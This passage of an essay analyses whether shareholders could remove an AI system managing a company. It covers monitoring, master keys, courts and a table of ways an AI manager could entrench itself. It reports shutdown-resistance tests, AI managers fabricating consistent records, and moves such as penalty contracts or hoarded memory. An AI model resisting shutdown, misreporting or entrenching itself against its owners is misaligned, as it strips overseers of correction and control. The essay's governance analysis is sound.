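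If Trammell is right about wealth, though, removing a manager could become easier for the few people who own a lot. Someone who owns an entire company has no other shareholders who could free-ride on their effort.

Fagan considers AI businesses whose owner nobody can identify. An automated newsletter could keep collecting subscriptions and paying for its servers after the record of its ownership was lost. An AI system might also create another without being told to, or a person might hide their connection to a business to avoid tax and liability. Fagan would normally give such a business to the owner of whatever it came from, as the law gives a calf to the owner of the cow. Where nobody can trace the origin and the software runs on a public cloud service, the business would go to the first person who gained access and took control. Governments or charities could pay bounties if capturing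 a business cost more than it was worth.

Fagan is concerned with tax and liability, but the second rule resembles a hostile takeover. The raider needs a decryption key instead of a majority of the votes, and pays no premium because there is no seller. Such a rule would give someone the right to dismiss the AI manager, but it would not return control to the original owners.

### Noticing bad management

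Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires resetting goals when necessary, a working cycle of observing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinates whose goals fit those of whoever is in control. A majority of the votes gives shareholders the right to set goals and little else. In a takeover, the bidder supplied most of the rest by noticing bad management, bringing a better team, winning the owners' consent and installing the new managers with legal backing. No owner has yet had to do this against a capable AI manager, so predicting whether the same steps would work involves guesswork.

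Raiders such as Pickens relied heavily on published documents. If the target's AI manager had written them, the raider would have been reading the manager's own account of its performance. Human managers also reported on their own performance, but an auditor could check their accounts against invoices, minutes and letters written by many people. An AI manager might write all of those records too, and could make them fully consistent.

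Owners would therefore need records that the manager cannot write, such as statements sent directly from the bank or confirmations from customers. Because the Andon Labs businesses had real bank accounts and took real payments, nobody had to rely on a model's reports of what it had sold. But even accurate figures can mislead, since an owner who judged those businesses only by profit would have chosen the manager that sold nothing.

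Share prices may also become less useful. Manne's argument depends on a market price that falls when management is bad, and a private company has no such price. Trammell reports that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, mainly because much of a modern company's value is in technology that outsiders find hard to assess. AI could strengthen that trend, or reverse it by making such technology easier to value.

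AI could make it much easier for owners to monitor managers. The shareholder in the first section held only one ten-thousandth of the votes, too few to justify an evening of reading, but AI software could read every contract and payment at very little cost. Arbel and colleagues' certificates would also create a permanent record of who authorised each action and who gave them that authority, whereas a human chief executive can make a deal over dinner without leaving such a record.

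A signature proves that a manager approved something, but not why. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that two AI systems may behave alike while pursuing different goals. They also discuss the fear that an AI system might behave well for years and then turn on its owners once it had enough resources. Owners could not predict this from past profits, however large.

### Finding a better manager

The three models in the Andon Labs test behaved differently enough to suggest that owners would have a real choice. GPT-6.2 Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising, and the Claude businesses made nearly all the sales. Owners could also test a replacement in ways they couldn't test a person. They could give it last year's records, ask what it would have done, and compare its answers with what happened, or run several candidates side by side for a month at little cost before appointing one.

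But most companies might choose among AI managers from only a few developers. If those managers shared a fault, replacing one with another would not fix it, and owners might not notice it. Morck and colleagues found that boards in the 1980s could recognise a manager who fell behind healthy competitors, but rarely acted when the whole industry was in trouble. If every airline used a similar AI manager with a similar weakness, no airline would fall behind the others because of it. A bidder's advisers might also overlook the weakness if they used the same software.

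This makes variety among AI systems valuable to owners even when one system is slightly better than the others. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could require developers to train models in different ways, to avoid a "monoculture of AI goals". Owners might also keep some people who understand the business, though this would cost money every year and look wasteful until they were needed.

It is also unclear what owners would have to replace. A company's AI manager might consist of a model, a set of instructions, years of stored memories and hundreds of subordinate agents. Arbel and colleagues argue that a model's underlying code may not be the right unit to consider, because the manager's goals could depend on its memories or on the whole group of agents. Owners who installed a new model but kept the old memories might change little. If they deleted the memories, they would lose much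 of what the company knew about its customers.

Companies already find it difficult to change AI suppliers. AI Founders' *Four Labs Shipped New Models in One Week. Switching Still Isn't Safe* (2026) reports that 58% of businesses that had tried to switch their main AI vendor said the switch failed or took far more effort than expected. This suggests that replacing AI software can be harder than cancelling a subscription, but because the figure combines failed switches with difficult ones, it doesn't show how often switching is impossible.

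Replacing a chief executive isn't easy either. A departing executive may demand severance pay or take colleagues to a competitor. An AI manager has no legal claim to a job, and the owners can keep running it as an adviser while its successor learns. An AI manager is probably cheaper to replace than an executive if the owners have prepared for it, but may be more expensive if they haven't.

### Deciding in time

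An American tender offer must stay open for at least four weeks, more than eight times as long as the entire 77-hour Andon Labs experiment. An AI manager could negotiate contracts, reorganise the company and answer all the bidder's arguments before shareholders had finished reading the first letter.

Human directors were also faster than shareholders, and could adopt a poison pill overnight. Shareholders don't have to match a manager's speed if they can stop it from making major changes while they decide. Under Arbel and colleagues' design, an AI system can hold a limited digital token that lets it, for example, approve purchases up to $100. Owners could use the same method to put a manager on caretaker terms during a contest, with authority to pay wages and fill orders but not to sell a division. (Arbel and colleagues propose the tokens for everyday delegation, not for takeovers.)

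AI systems could also help owners vote. Most people who invest through funds leave voting to the fund manager. Several large fund managers now let investors choose from a menu of voting policies, but *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2% of eligible investors took part in Vanguard's pilot. The paper proposes giving each investor an AI representative that would learn the investor's views from questions and interviews, then predict how they would vote on each proposal.

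The fund would weight each prediction by the investor's share of the fund. Suppose three investors own 40%, 35% and 25% of a fund, and their representatives put the chances that they would vote to dismiss a manager at 90%, 45% and 40%. The weighted average is

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.62

so the fund could cast 62% of its votes for dismissal, or all of them if it follows the majority. If the fund instead turned each prediction into a yes or a no before adding them up, only the first investor would count as a yes, and support would be 40%. Fulay and colleagues leave both methods open, although in this example the choice between them decides whether the manager survives.

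They suggest testing the representatives against investors' real votes, and list several risks. Predictions may be less accurate for some groups than for others, and investors who delegate everything may forget how to judge a company. The representatives might also estimate what an investor would think after studying the question, rather than what the investor thinks now. That could produce better decisions, but the investor would find it hard to tell a good estimate from a manipulated one.

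If AI representatives made voting easy, thousands of small shareholders could reach a considered decision within hours, which would weaken the oldest obstacle in the market for corporate control. But shareholders would gain less if their representatives ran on the same model as the manager they were judging, or relied on reports the manager had written. The Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders had a similar problem, because management picked the proxy committee that voted on their behalf.

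### Taking back the keys

A human chief executive who loses a board vote has to leave, because staff stop following orders and the bank stops accepting that person's signature. An AI manager acts through passwords, digital keys and accounts with suppliers. Dismissing it means cancelling all of them, including any it opened itself. Mona, for instance, set up the café's accounts with its wholesalers.

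Whether human owners could remove an AI manager depends mainly on who holds the master key. In Arbel and colleagues' proposal, the human owner first gives the A-corp's certificate to a high-level AI manager. Anyone with the master key can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager can also issue narrower tokens to subordinate agents and cancel them later, which works well for dismissing subordinates. But if the manager holds the only master key, the owners cannot dismiss it themselves and must ask the registry, the bank or a court to recognise a new key.

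Arbel and colleagues note that an owner who disliked what an A-corp did with its money might take all the assets as dividends and wind the company up. The owner could do this only if they still had access to the assets. The simplest protection is a second key that overrides the manager's, held by people the manager cannot instruct.

It is uncertain whether an AI manager would resist removal. It would have no salary to lose, but being switched off would make almost any goal harder to achieve. Arbel and colleagues recount that when Palisade Research tested in 2025 whether models would interfere with their own shutdown, OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when researchers told them that no other copy existed and they would never run again.

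These were artificial tests of models that developers have since replaced, and they don't show that a current model would fight its owners for a company. Developers also train models to accept correction and shutdown, which a board can't do with a chief executive. If the training works reliably, AI managers would be easier to remove than human ones. But owners would have to trust the training without an easy way to check it, and they might discover that it had failed only when they tried to remove an AI manager.

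Owners could also reduce what a manager loses when dismissed. Anthropic has promised to preserve the models it retires, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown pose safety risks. The promise resembles a golden parachute, which makes an executive less likely to resist a takeover, though Anthropic does not make this comparison. Arbel and colleagues point out that preserving a model would help only if what survives shares the goals of the system being shut down. It would not help if those goals depend on memories that the owners delete.

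### Whether courts and police would help

Today a court could support the owners by giving orders to the directors, the bank and the company that hosts the software, without having to order the AI system to do anything. People who refused could be fined or jailed. The AI manager could hardly appeal. Fagan calls the idea of an AI business suing its human owner fanciful, if not procedurally impossible.

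That answer holds only if the people at the bank and the hosting company can act. In a comment under Trammell's essay, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author lists what keeps the state under human control: human minds do its thinking, humans staff its security forces, and people can revolt and vote. The commenter argues that human labour will lose its importance in all of these areas at about the same time as in the economy. Elections might continue, but a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or obedience would have less reason to respect the result.

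Trammell replies in advance that people can have power because they are able to cause destruction, for example by releasing an engineered virus, even when nobody needs them for production. Trammell doesn't recommend blackmail, and hopes that with some imagination societies can spread enough power to give everyone a say. The comment objects that such weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and would give that state a reason to keep its population small and closely watched. The objection is convincing, and a threat of mass killing would be a terrible basis for shareholders' rights even if it worked.

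Arbel and colleagues are more hopeful about ordinary politics, because humans would still vote and could tax A-corps, license them or keep them out of critical industries. The researchers add that AI-run companies would benefit from secure property and contracts, and so would have reason to act together against one that broke the rules. This may hold when one AI-run company steals from another, but it is less obvious why the others would help human shareholders dismiss a manager, since the same precedent could be used against them.

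Removal could still work if judges or police use AI. A court can use software to sort its files and still order a bank to cancel a key. Removal becomes doubtful when the systems in the court, the bank and the company share a fault, or when nobody in those institutions can act without them. The owners of a single company can do almost nothing about that danger, and would have to rely on governments to keep people in enough of the important positions.

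### How an AI manager could entrench itself

Human managers needed lawyers to invent the poison pill, judges to approve it, and legislators to pass anti-takeover laws in order to entrench themselves. This took years and left a public record, so opponents could object. The nearest equivalents for AI managers are speculative, and no source in the debate sets them out this way.

| Human managers' defence | Possible equivalent under AI management | Who could undo it |
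|---|---|---|
| Poison pill | Contracts that let lenders or suppliers withdraw if the owners replace the manager | Courts, or owners who reserve the right to approve such contracts |
| Staggered board | Authority spread over many agents that owners can replace only one at a time | Whoever holds a key that cancels all of them |
| Control of the proxy form | Control of the records and summaries that owners rely on | Independent auditors and banks |
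| Loyal staff who threaten to leave | Essential knowledge that only the manager's memory contains | Owners who keep their own copy |
| State anti-takeover laws | Laws that give AI systems a right to keep their positions | Legislatures |

An AI manager could set up most of these defences, other than new laws, without asking a judge or legislator. It could also become entrenched without intending to, as the Pennsylvania Railroad's managers did. If it kept no written procedures because it didn't need them, it would become hard to replace.

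On the other hand, an AI manager would have a far weaker legal position than Airgas's directors, who could persuade a court that they were protecting shareholders from a low price. The law does not presume that software acts in good faith. It does presume this of the company's human directors, who might use that presumption to keep the AI in place if they believed the company could not manage without it.

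### A bar on frustrating removal

Britain forbids directors to frustrate a bid without shareholders' approval, for example by selling assets or issuing shares. Once owners began to consider replacing an AI manager, a similar rule would also have to stop it from changing passwords, deleting records, moving money to new accounts, copying itself to other computers, or signing contracts that penalised its removal. The manager could still argue that the owners were making a mistake, as British directors can.

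The British rule takes effect only when a bid has arrived or seems imminent. An AI manager might predict a challenge months ahead from shareholders' questions and act before the rule takes effect, so some of the restrictions would have to apply all the time. Owners could always keep control of keys, backups and contracts that impose penalties for removing the manager, because a manager rarely needs full discretion over these to run the business well.

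British directors obey the Takeover Code because they care about their reputations and can face penalties. AI managers would need technical limits as well, such as a bank that refuses large transfers during a takeover contest unless a human director also signs. Someone would also have to decide which of an AI manager's thousands of small decisions were meant to obstruct the owners. Judges infer human directors' motives from documents and testimony. An investigator could rerun an AI manager's decision, which is impossible with a human board, by giving a copy the same information with every trace of the bid removed and checking whether it decided the same way. The results might vary from run to run, and the copy might recognise the test.

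### Owners with every share

Suppose four pension funds own all 100 million shares of the company in the earlier example. The shares are worth $40 each under an AI manager and could be worth $60 under a better one. There is no bidder and no poison pill, and all four funds want to replace the manager.

Under the first section's condition, a contest is worthwhile if *s* × *p* × *G* > *C*. The funds together have *s* = 1 and *G* = $2 billion. If changing managers costs $300 million, they should go ahead as long as the new manager has a more than 15% chance of delivering the improvement. Complete ownership removes the collective action problem, but *p* still depends on what the funds can find out, and *C* depends on how replaceable the manager is. If the old manager has signed contracts that would cost the company $2.1 billion on its removal, replacing it is a bad investment even if success is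 certain, and the manager is entrenched although the funds hold every vote.

In a case with no such contracts, funds that have prepared well receive bank statements directly, hold a master key that overrides the manager's, and have tested a rival system on copies of the company's data. The human directors vote on Monday morning. The bank and the hosting company cancel the old keys, and the new manager begins work that afternoon. Some orders are mishandled, but the removal succeeds and takes much less time than the two annual elections that a staggered board could require.

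Now suppose only the AI manager holds the master key. The directors' vote is just as valid, but the old manager still controls the company's accounts and machines. The directors take their resolution to the bank and then to a judge, and replacing every key takes three weeks. The company generates only about $35 million of cash in that time, but a manager that resisted could do far more damage by selling the shipping line or pledging it to a lender. The directors still manage to remove it, because people outside the company can check who the directors are and act on their instructions, but the owners may get back a smaller company.

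Removal fails if the bank, the hosting company and the court all rely on systems that accept the old key as proof of authority, and no employee can overrule those systems. The funds could own every share and win their case but still be unable to move the company's money. Selling the company to a raider would not help, because the raider would be in the same position.

The threat of breaking up the company might give the funds some protection before matters went that far. If its ships, factories and brands would sell for $3 billion without the manager's help, liquidating now would lose the funds $1 billion compared with the current market value. They would do better to liquidate if the manager's performance pushed the company's value below $3 billion. The threat is weaker at a company whose main asset is its AI manager's knowledge, and it depends on the funds being able to prove that they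 own the company. If the only register of shareholders were a file that the manager kept, the funds could find themselves competing with strangers to be the first to get in, like the lost owner of Fagan's newsletter.
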